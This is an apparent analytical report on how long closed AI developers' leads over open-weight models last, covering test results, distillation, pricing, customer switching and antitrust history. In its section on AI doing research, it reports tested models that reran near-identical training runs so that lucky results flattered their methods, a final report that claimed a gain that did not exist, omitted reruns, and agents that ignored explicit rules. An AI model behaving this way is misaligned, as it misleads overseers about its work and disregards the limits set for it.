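| Epoch AI's index, January to May | Best available | 4 |
| CAISI, five subjects, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Artificial Analysis index, June | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, overall, July | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
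| AISI, cyber, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture, September | Best available | 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 |

There is no clear trend in the gap between open-weight and closed models. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July and has stayed about there, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month. If the gap is steady, open-weight models are improving about as fast as closed ones.

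Some leads have lasted longer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first model to reason at length before answering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that 11 months later, open models still hadn't matched it on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

A lead also earns nothing from customers who can't buy the model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected security teams because it was so good at breaking into software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that an open-weight model with similar abilities had arrived.

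### Why the tests disagree

GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on one index and six months behind on another. Much of the difference comes from the choice of test questions, as CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show.

| Test | Public questions? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition math (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
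| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-Bench) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |

Both models score close to perfect on the math and science tests, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Developers can also raise scores by training on public questions or very similar ones, without making the model better at anything else, and they choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, built PortBench itself and kept the PortBench questions private. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern, matching GPT-5.5 in math but scoring 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

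DeepSeek did badly even on the hacking challenges, which are public, so secrecy isn't the whole explanation. Long, difficult tasks seem to separate the models more than short questions do, whether or not the tasks are public.

To combine the tests, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to ratings on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time, which is a big difference for a customer who has to pay for mistakes.

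Converting scores into months adds uncertainty. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days apart in April 2026 and scored 149.9 and 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had reached GLM-5.1's score eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score five months earlier. A difference of less than 2 points therefore changes the estimated lag from eight months to five, and the margin of error on each score is several points wide.

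A business's own work resembles PortBench more than it does a published math contest, because no developer has trained on it. Therefore, six to eight months is probably a better estimate of a developer's lead on difficult work than three or four. For routine work, the lead may be worth very little from the start, because an older open-weight model is already good enough.

### What happened when Kimi K3 arrived

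Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to release its weights by July 27. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the first open-weight model of that size. The model uses only 16 of its 896 specialized parts, called experts, at a time.

Moonshot conceded that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading closed models that summer. But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Artificial Analysis results that ranked K3 above GPT-5.5, which was only twelve weeks old. K3 also led WebDev Arena, a blind coding comparison, within hours of its launch, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

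Government testers were less impressed, though they tested only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws in web browser software. The best closed models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten tries and got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 was still the best open-weight model they had tested.

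K3 was also expensive by Chinese standards. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, more than three times the price of Kimi K2.6. A typical task cost about $0.94, half as much as with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but about the same as with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then listed Sol's output tokens at twice the price of K3's, so K3 presumably needed many more tokens for the same task.

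The weights are free to download, but running them takes a lot of hardware. At 4 bits each, the 2.8 trillion weights fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory. The model page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as suitable, but for efficient use Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them. At $10 an hour for each chip, the low end of what SpaceX charged small customers for Blackwell chips in November, 64 chips cost $5.6 million a year. A company that spends less than that on tokens has little reason to run its own copy unless it needs to keep its data in-house. Most customers would instead buy K3 from Moonshot or another host. During a chip shortage, a substitute model can gain customers only as fast as its hosts find chips to serve them, and Moonshot had so little computing capacity that it had to pause new subscriptions.

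Closed developers were soon selling better or cheaper models. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, before the deadline for K3's weights, and it took first place in Artificial Analysis' ranking, according to the blog Build Fast with AI (2026). By late August OpenAI had cut Sol's output price by a third, to $20 per million tokens. Anthropic can't have built Opus 5 in response to K3, since training takes much longer than eight days. K3 could have affected the price cuts, though OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to each other and their own costs were falling.

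*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47 percent in the quarter when K3 came out, despite its price cuts. Many customers who could have switched to K3 evidently didn't, at least in its first ten weeks.

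### How much distillation helps

Training on a stronger model's answers needs less compute than training from scratch because the stronger model has already done the hardest part, finding good answers.

Suppose a new model solves a difficult programming task once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens. On its own, it generates about 2 million tokens for every success it can learn from. A stronger model that succeeds half the time can produce an example for it to learn from with only 40,000 tokens, one-fiftieth as many. The new model still needs general training first, or it won't learn much from the examples.

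In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called distillation "much more compute-efficient" than training from scratch. He argued that it lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. A remaining lag is plausible because a follower can't collect a model's answers until it is released and then needs time to train on them.

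Amodei gave no figures in July. In February, Anthropic complained about 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 2,000 tokens each, these would contain 32 billion tokens, while developers train base models on many trillions. This makes it unlikely that Chinese models got most of their ability from Claude. The exchanges could still matter, because well-chosen examples of difficult work teach a model more than ordinary web pages do. Anthropic would also benefit if governments restricted its competitors, although Amodei denies that this is his aim.

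A follower can nearly match a leading model with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, one-eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5, and came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. Distillation, better data and better training methods may each account for some of that saving. Elon Musk's Grok 4 used an estimated 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

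Chinese developers also invent techniques themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that many people were surprised by how unconventional K3's techniques were. One new component compresses what the model remembers of a long text, and another lets later stages of the calculation use selected information from earlier ones. Moonshot is unlikely to have copied this design from another model's answers, because answers reveal very little about how a model was built. Moonshot says that the new design, together with better data and training methods, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, which would mean that K3 needs about 40 percent of the compute to reach the same quality.

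Other useful ideas come from public research. An open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible produced Muon, a better way of adjusting a model's weights during training (METR, 2026). Zhipu used Muon in GLM-4.5, Moonshot used it in Kimi K2, and K3 uses an extended version.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking. Developers of closed models block many requests for help with attacks, so a rival can collect few good answers to copy. If this explanation is right, blocking distillation in other subjects could widen those gaps too, but nobody has measured by how much. Legal remedies against distillation are weak, and rivals would still have public research and their own inventions.

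### Earning back 3 billion dollars

Suppose a closed model cost $3 billion to train and brings in $500 million a month after the cost of serving customers. At that rate, it repays its training cost in six months. If an open-weight substitute appears after three months and halves the income, the model has earned $1.5 billion by then and needs six more months to earn the other $1.5 billion at $250 million a month. Repayment therefore takes nine months in all.

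| Substitute appears after | Training repaid after | Result if the model sells for 6 months | Result if it sells for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | −$0.75 billion | +$0.75 billion |
| 4 months | 8 months | −$0.5 billion | +$1 billion |
| 8 months | 6 months | $0 | +$2 billion |
| Never | 6 months | $0 | +$3 billion |

For a model that sells for a year, each additional month before the substitute arrives is worth $250 million. The difference between Epoch AI's four-month gap and CAISI's eight-month gap is therefore worth $1 billion, a third of the training cost. A model that sells for only six months can't make a profit in this example even if no substitute appears.

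A developer can keep all its customers and still lose half its gross profit. For example, if its gross margin is 75 percent and it cuts its price by 37.5 percent to keep them, it earns half as much on each request. The loss is smaller if its serving costs fall at the same time, as Anthropic's did with Opus 5.5.

But assuming that income halves may be too pessimistic. If the substitute took only 10 percent of the income after three months, the developer would recover its training cost in 6.3 months instead of six. For Anthropic, the quarter after K3's launch looks more like this milder case, though one quarter is too short to show how many customers will eventually leave.

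The example also assumes that income is constant from the first day. In practice, a new model gains customers quickly and then loses many of them to newer closed models, often from the same developer. Anthropic doesn't lose a customer who moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5, but it has to pay to train both models. It can stay ahead of open-weight developers by releasing new models often, if each one brings in enough money before the next replaces it.

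A lead is worth most while even the best models are worse than customers want. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Customers with similar work still have reason to pay for a better model. Once an open-weight model meets their standard, a better closed model may be worth only a little extra to them.

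### When AI does the research

All these estimates assume that people direct most AI research. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't build AI systems that build AI systems, and OpenAI is working on such systems too. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI able to design its own successor could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims that Claude could already handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

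Automated research could make a lead grow, because the developer with the best model could use it to build the next one faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how large this advantage could be. METR randomly gave researchers either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. With Fable 5, they worked 1.8 times as fast, achieving in about 4.4 hours what took eight with Opus 4.6.

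Suppose this speedup applied to all AI research, and a leading developer, four months ahead, kept its new model to itself. In the next four months it would do work that takes its rival more than seven, so its lead would grow to over seven months. If both could use the new model, both would speed up. The rival would then need only 2.2 months to do the work that separates them, and the leader would have less time to earn back its training costs.

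To keep the advantage, then, the leader might have to give up the income from selling its best model. Refusing to sell only to rivals might not be enough, because they can open accounts under other names. Amodei concedes that the ability to build AI could spread through the whole economy. It has already begun to reach open-weight developers. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the work of speeding up the low-level programs that run K3 on its chips.

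METR's result came from a small pilot on one task, speeding up a script, which is much easier to automate than having a good idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test that Epoch AI published in October 2026. A recent paper had described a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models being tested had never seen that paper and had to invent a technique that was as good. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

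By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but its technique made training much slower. Epoch AI's estimate after adjusting for the slowdown was 15 percent, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, though its final report claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make their methods look better. Fable 5 called this fishing in its notes but mentioned the reruns only briefly in its report, and Sol didn't report them at all.

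Newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still didn't match it. This suggests that a published idea can be hard to copy well, which gives some protection to a developer with skilled staff. In a separate test of open-ended research, agents ignored explicit rules about how to spend their time, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

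These results could soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say the latest models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

If models become good researchers, anyone who can run them will have plenty of ideas to test. But testing ideas takes chips, and Anthropic has at least 25 times as much computing capacity as most leading Chinese developers. Its lead might then last longer, but because that lead would depend more on computing capacity, the companies that rent chips to Anthropic could charge it more.

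## How easily customers switch, and what the history of software shows

A developer loses income to a rival that catches up only if customers switch to the rival's model, which they can do in seconds on OpenRouter. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies how customers there switch between models and compares them with companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

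### Prices and turnover on OpenRouter

OpenRouter had listed 253 models by January 2025 and 651 by December. Most of the new developers released open weights, and the number of closed developers stayed at ten from April onward. The OECD, which counts differently, found 22 active language models in January 2024 and 453 in April 2026. It also found that eight developers each offered the best quality available at some price point, up from two about three years earlier.

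Demirer and colleagues estimate that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. The 80 percent fall in the OECD's index is much smaller, probably because the index covers the whole market, not just the cheapest model at one level of quality. Yet customers still paid roughly $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, because they kept moving to better models, though rarely to the very best. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7 on the quality index, but nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less.

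Customers also dropped models quickly. The ten models that handled about 60 percent of tokens in December, up from 30 percent in September, did not exist in February. But some of this switching was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues looked at only about 20 days on either side of each launch, so they would have missed a switch by a company that first spent three months testing a competitor's model.

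MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that older models often keep users after a better one arrives, even on OpenRouter. It suggests that testing a replacement may cost more than it appears to, or that users have built their applications around the old model.

To measure how demand responds to price, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model. They estimated

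log Q = β log P + other factors,

where Q is the number of tokens a host sells in a day, P is its price, and the other factors include speed. They found β = −1.11, which means that a host that charges 10 percent less sells about 11 percent more. That is far weaker than the response in Bertrand's model, but OpenRouter's software picks the host for many requests, so the estimate doesn't reflect customers' choices alone.

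Part of that 11 percent is business taken from other hosts, so demand for AI as a whole must respond less to price, at least in the short run. This supports Amodei's case for healthy margins. In the Cournot formula, a market elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1 doubles the margin of three equal firms to 67 percent. But companies need time to find uses for cheaper AI, so demand probably responds more over several years.

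Azure's customers switched between models less. In mid-2025 slightly more than half of them used only one model in a given month, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most of those that used several still gave one model more than 90 percent of their work, and Demirer and colleagues interpret their use of the others as experimentation. Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models at the time, so even customers that used several models may not have been comparing developers.

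### The discount that few customers took

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens and collected about 96 percent of revenue, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with 23 cents for open-weight models. The open-weight models in use scored about 90 percent as high as the closed ones on a graduate-level science test. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 in science and programming at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 had far more users.

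Nagle and Yue then checked whether price and quality could explain the difference in use:

log(tokens) = a·log(price) + b·(test scores) + c·(open weights) + error.

Their estimates of c ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since e^(−1.0) is 0.37 and e^(−2.1) is 0.12, an open-weight model was used 63 to 88 percent less than a closed model with the same price and scores. This is a correlation, and some versions of the estimate were not statistically significant.

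Buyers can have sensible reasons to pay more for closed models. Tests may not measure reliability, companies have adapted their prompts to one model, and an established supplier is easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Other reasons are mistaken, such as the belief that a Chinese model on an American server must send data to China. Nagle and Yue couldn't tell which reasons matter most. If the main reason is ignorance, the closed developers' advantage should fade as buyers learn, but the cost of adapting software could preserve it for longer.

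Nagle and Yue calculate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models wherever a cheaper open-weight model scored higher. That figure is probably much too high. They assume that businesses spent $35.1 billion on API access, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue that year was $17.7 billion, including ChatGPT subscriptions.

Menlo Ventures' estimates of Anthropic's share of this market rose from 24 to 40 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026). If all of Anthropic's $4.6 billion came from API sales, the market was worth between $11.5 billion and $19 billion. The same 71 percent saving would then be $8 billion to $14 billion. Customers could have saved some of that without open-weight models, by replacing old closed models with newer, cheaper ones.

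### The move to open-weight models in 2026

In 2026 many more customers chose cheaper open-weight models, but estimates of how many vary widely. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a routing service similar to OpenRouter. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz) gives a mid-2026 snapshot of OpenRouter, where the share was 69 percent. The payments company Ramp, which sees what its business customers buy, found far less use of open-weight models.

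| Measure in 2026 | Open-weight share |
|---|---|
| OpenRouter, tokens, mid-year | 69% |
| Vercel, tokens, August | 56% |
| Vercel, tokens, June | 29% |
| Vercel, spending, June | Under 4% |
| Ramp, AI-buying companies that pay a service offering open-weight models, July | 6.1% |
| Ramp, all companies that use open-weight or Chinese models, September | 3.6% |

*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) gives Ramp's July figure, and Fortune (2026) gives the September figure.

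Much of the disagreement comes from counting tokens instead of dollars. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29 percent of Vercel's tokens but less than 4 percent of spending, while Anthropic's models accounted for 32 percent of tokens and 61 percent of spending (Vercel 2026). An average Anthropic token therefore cost at least about 14 times as much as an average open-weight token. A developer that keeps the difficult work can lose most of the tokens on a routing service without losing much revenue.

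Routing services also attract unusual customers. OpenRouter handled at most about 1 percent of the market in 2025, by Nagle and Yue's estimates, and its users chose a service designed for switching between models. Data from Vercel and OpenRouter exclude direct contracts with developers, ChatGPT subscriptions, and models that companies run on their own servers. When the investment firm a16z surveyed technology chiefs at large companies, 78 percent said their companies regularly used OpenAI's models, though OpenAI had a fairly small share on OpenRouter.

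Ramp's data have different weaknesses. Axios notes that Ramp's customers are more enthusiastic about technology than most businesses and that the data omit free AI tools. The data may also miss open-weight models that companies pay for through a general cloud bill.

Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote in August that the growth of open-weight models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. But companies were saving money by choosing cheaper Anthropic models. Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the tokens they bought from Anthropic and 11 percent of their spending on its models. Kharazian concluded that Fable 5's price had reached the limit of what businesses would pay.

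Some large companies have moved a good deal of work to open-weight models. AT&T ran about 40 percent of its AI work on them in the autumn and aimed for 70 percent within a year, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend $1 million on AI over the year. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it began sending some requests to open-weight models.

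Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. The startup Lindy AI says it cut its inference costs by 90 percent by switching from Anthropic to DeepSeek, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

Other companies did not switch. The head of the startup Comment.io said that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his team then spends weeks fixing its mistakes (Michigan Public, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). In August, an AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC said that clients were interested in open-weight models but not yet using them at scale (Kulp, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, 2026).

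The size of the bill helps explain which companies switch models. AT&T uses 45 billion tokens a day. If it shifts another 30 percent of them to cheaper models and saves $1.63 per million, the average price gap that Nagle and Yue found, it will save about $8 million a year, enough to pay for plenty of testing. A company with a thousandth of AT&T's usage would save $8,000, perhaps less than it costs to have one engineer compare the models for two weeks. Customers who ignored the discount in 2025 may have been too small for it to matter.

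### Changing a model and replacing an agent

AT&T, Tinder and Thomson Reuters each replaced a model behind their own software. Their engineers had to test the new model, rewrite some prompts and watch for errors, but they kept the documents and the program around the model in place. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built its latest model on Kimi K3 after years of adapting models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Law firms that use Harvey don't have to switch anything when it changes models.

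Replacing an agent takes more work. An agent that handles a company's invoices may store records of which suppliers send duplicates, have permission to read email and approve payments, and follow a procedure that staff have corrected for months. The company has to move those records to the new agent, grant the permissions again after a security review, rebuild the procedure, and run both agents side by side until it trusts the new one.

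The difference between changing a model and replacing an agent could decide whether a cheaper rival gets the business. If a company spends $1 million a year and the rival charges 30 percent less, switching saves $300,000 a year. Suppose each employee who works on the switch costs $200,000 a year. Changing a model might take one engineer a month, which costs about $17,000 and is recovered in three weeks. Replacing an agent might take ten people half a year, which costs $1 million and takes more than three years to recover. Both products will have changed considerably by then.

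No usage data from 2026 measure this second switching cost, because routing services count tokens and Ramp counts payments. The OECD warns that as agents become more deeply connected to companies' computer systems, security concerns could raise switching costs and push customers toward AI bundled with security products. How hard it is to switch also depends largely on who stores the agent's memory. If a company keeps the agent's notes and procedures in its own files, a new agent can start by reading them.

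### What protected software profits

IBM included software in the price of its mainframe computers until 1969. That June, a few months after the government sued it for monopolization, it announced separate prices for some programs, and independent software companies could then compete for those sales. IBM kept earning well on the machines because customers had years of programs that ran only on them. Its rivals responded by building compatible machines. From 1975 Amdahl sold mainframes that ran IBM's operating system, so customers could switch to Amdahl's machines without rewriting their programs.

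IBM had the same problem with its personal computer. Copyright protected the code of the small program that started the machine, but not what the program did. Compaq wrote its own version and was selling compatible computers by 1983. Most of the profit in PCs went to Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the parts that nearly every PC maker needed.

Microsoft's main protection from competitors was the number of programs written for Windows. Developers wrote for the system with the most users, and users bought the system with the most programs. The judge in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft found that Windows ran over 70,000 applications, while IBM's competing OS/2 had about 2,500 at its peak. Microsoft also needed copyright, which stopped PC makers from installing Windows without paying. But copyright didn't stop IBM from selling OS/2, and it didn't help Apple, which sued Microsoft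 for imitating the look of the Macintosh and lost.

Database companies keep customers more through the difficulty of switching than through network effects. Companies store their orders and accounts in Oracle's databases, and their other programs rely on the details of how those databases work. Oracle has typically charged 22 percent of the license price each year for support, so a customer's support fees exceed the license price in less than five years. In 2019 Amazon announced that it had moved nearly 7,500 of its own databases off Oracle. Even though Amazon sells databases itself, the move took years and involved more than a hundred teams. The move cut Amazon's database costs by more than 60 percent.

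| Business | Kind of profit | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 1969 | Net profit | 13% |
| Microsoft's Windows division, Jul–Sep 2002 | Operating profit | 86% |
| Oracle's software support, fiscal 2013 | Revenue minus direct costs | Over 90% |
| Red Hat, fiscal 2019 | Operating profit | 15% |
| Amazon's cloud, AWS, Jul–Sep 2025 | Operating profit | 35% |

These margins aren't strictly comparable, because Oracle's leaves out research and sales costs and IBM's is after tax, but the Windows margin is still unusually high.

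### Where free software moved the money

Linux, a free operating system, made it hard to charge much for server operating systems. Red Hat sold support for Linux and earned a modest profit. Amazon made far more by renting out servers that run Linux and hosting free programs that other companies had written. Two of those companies, MongoDB in 2018 and Elastic in 2021, changed their licenses to restrict how cloud companies could sell their software. Amazon then developed its own version of Elastic's software from the last free release.

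Google gave Android to phone makers and earned its income from search advertising and app sales on the phones. A lawyer for Oracle told a court in 2016 that Android had brought Google $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit. Oracle had sued Google for copying part of the interface of Java, a programming system Oracle owned. The Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021, so the copyright owner again received no share of the money.

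Something similar is happening with open-weight models. Nolan reports that Moonshot is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from hosting Kimi K3, which would spare it MongoDB's problem. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a developer, so developers must be counting on later gains.

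Companies in related businesses are also investing. Gillin reports that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, where most open-weight developers publish their models, and Nvidia can sell chips to run any of those models. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that businesses built around open models will together capture more value than the frontier developers, but that this value will be divided among many companies.

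### How far the comparison holds

Network effects are weaker in AI, because a new Claude user does little for existing ones. Most applications can work with several models, whereas a Windows program needed expensive changes to run on OS/2. Developers could still build network effects like those of Windows around their agents. *KI ist anders*, by the blogger asator, quotes a later version of Demirer and colleagues' study, which describes applications that turn models into usable products as still "in their infancy" outside a few industries.

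Each use of AI also costs money. Microsoft could let ten million people try a program for almost nothing, but ten million free users who each need $5 of computing a month cost a developer $600 million a year. This makes it more expensive to win customers with giveaways, although the head of Comment.io thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are doing that with cheap subscriptions. The cost per use also weakens the parallel with Linux, because even if the weights of Kimi K3 are free, customers still have to pay for the chips to run it. Some of the money they save on a closed developer's markup goes to the owners of those chips.

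Customers could find AI harder to leave than older software because it may learn more about them. An Oracle database holds a company's records, while an agent may also learn how staff use those records, which rules they ignore and who has to approve an exception. But coding agents could also make switching cheaper, because they can do much of the rewriting that made Amazon's move off Oracle so slow.

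### What lock-in would look like

Customers may stay with the best model simply because it is the best, so the most useful evidence of lock-in would come from a developer that falls behind. If a rival's agent worked equally well and cost 30 percent less, and the developer still had nearly all its customers a year later, switching costs would be the likely reason. On Vercel, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11 percent to 29 percent between April and June 2026, so customers there can move within months. Comparable figures for agents would have to come from developers, which don't publish how many customers stay or what they pay over time.

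Prices at renewal would also help show whether customers are locked in, because a developer can charge locked-in customers more than new ones for the same service. Its gross margin on agents would stay high even while competition reduced its margin on the API. Contracts that stop customers from taking an agent's memory with them would be an earlier sign of lock-in.

The number of suppliers each company uses is harder to interpret. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian reports that 16 percent of Ramp's businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share of a year earlier. Kharazian thinks they may be giving different teams different tools, or trying out a second supplier before choosing one. If the overlap shrinks while prices keep falling, companies have probably just chosen a supplier, but if it shrinks and renewal prices rise, they may no longer be able to leave.

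## Antitrust, security rules and access to models

Governments can affect competition among suppliers in two ways, and American officials used both in 2026. If a supplier's customers can no longer leave, a government can order it to let rivals compete. A government can also shield suppliers from competition, sometimes unintentionally, by limiting who may buy chips or release a model.

### Three antitrust remedies

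In 1956 AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, and owned Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor. The government had sued to make AT&T sell Western Electric. In the settlement, AT&T kept the subsidiary but had to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents for free.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, estimate that free licensing increased innovation based on Bell's patents by 17 percent, mostly among young and small companies. In the 2020 journal version, they compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and found that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. A likely explanation is that free patents were of little use to telephone equipment makers while AT&T, the biggest customer, still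 bought from Western Electric.

A court couldn't apply this remedy directly to AI, because developers protect model weights mostly through secrecy rather than patents. It would have to order a developer to hand over the weights, or to let rivals resell the model at a regulated price. An order that covered only models more than a year old would give rivals weaker models than they can already download, since open-weight models are three to eight months behind the frontier.

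An order that covered current models would help rivals much more, but whether anyone trained the next model would depend on the royalty. Suppose training a model costs $3 billion and customers use 1,000 trillion tokens over its life. A royalty of $3 per million tokens would repay the training. If only half of training runs produce a model worth selling, the royalty has to be $6, and a regulator who looked only at the successful run would set it too low.

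In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by keeping rival web browsers off new PCs, but threw out an order to split the company. The settlement that followed barred Microsoft from punishing PC makers that promoted rival software and required it to disclose technical details that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows. Windows stayed hugely profitable. The settlement may have mattered more for later products, because it made it harder for Microsoft to use Windows against Google's search engine, though nobody knows how hard Microsoft would have tried. A similar order today might require makers of office software to give outside AI agents the same access to files as their own agents.

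The Google search case already extends to AI. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying phone makers, browser companies and wireless carriers to make its search engine the exclusive default. According to the Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google paid them $26.3 billion in 2021, and about half of American searches came through these agreements. Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025.

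| What the government wanted | What Mehta ordered | Closest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| An end to exclusive deals | Yes, including for the Gemini app | Phone makers and clouds could always offer rival models |
| No payments for default placement | Google may pay, but partners can change the default every year | No payments to make one assistant the default |
| Data for rivals | A one-time copy of some search-index data, and some data on users' searches | Sharing records of which answers users accepted |
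| Search results for rivals to use | For five years, covering up to 40% of a rival's searches in the first year and less each year after | Letting rivals resell the model under their own names |
| The sale of the Chrome browser | No | Selling off an application such as ChatGPT |

MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that the ban on exclusive deals lasts six years. The ban may change little by itself. Suppose Google earns $30 a year from a phone user's searches and a rival with a weaker advertising business would earn $15. Google can pay the phone maker $16 for the default position, more than the rival would earn, and keep $14. If the judge had banned such payments, the phone maker might have chosen the rival. But it might also have stayed with Google because its customers prefer it, and Google would then have kept the whole $30. The $26.3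 billion that Google paid to companies with customers of their own was a large share of its search profits, and a payment ban could have let Google keep that money.

Mehta rejected the payment ban because it might hurt those companies and their customers. He also thought AI companies had enough money to bid for default positions themselves. AI companies that plan to compete in search can also receive Google's data and results, so some of Google's search income could move to developers such as OpenAI. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) objects that the order reaches AI markets the trial never examined.

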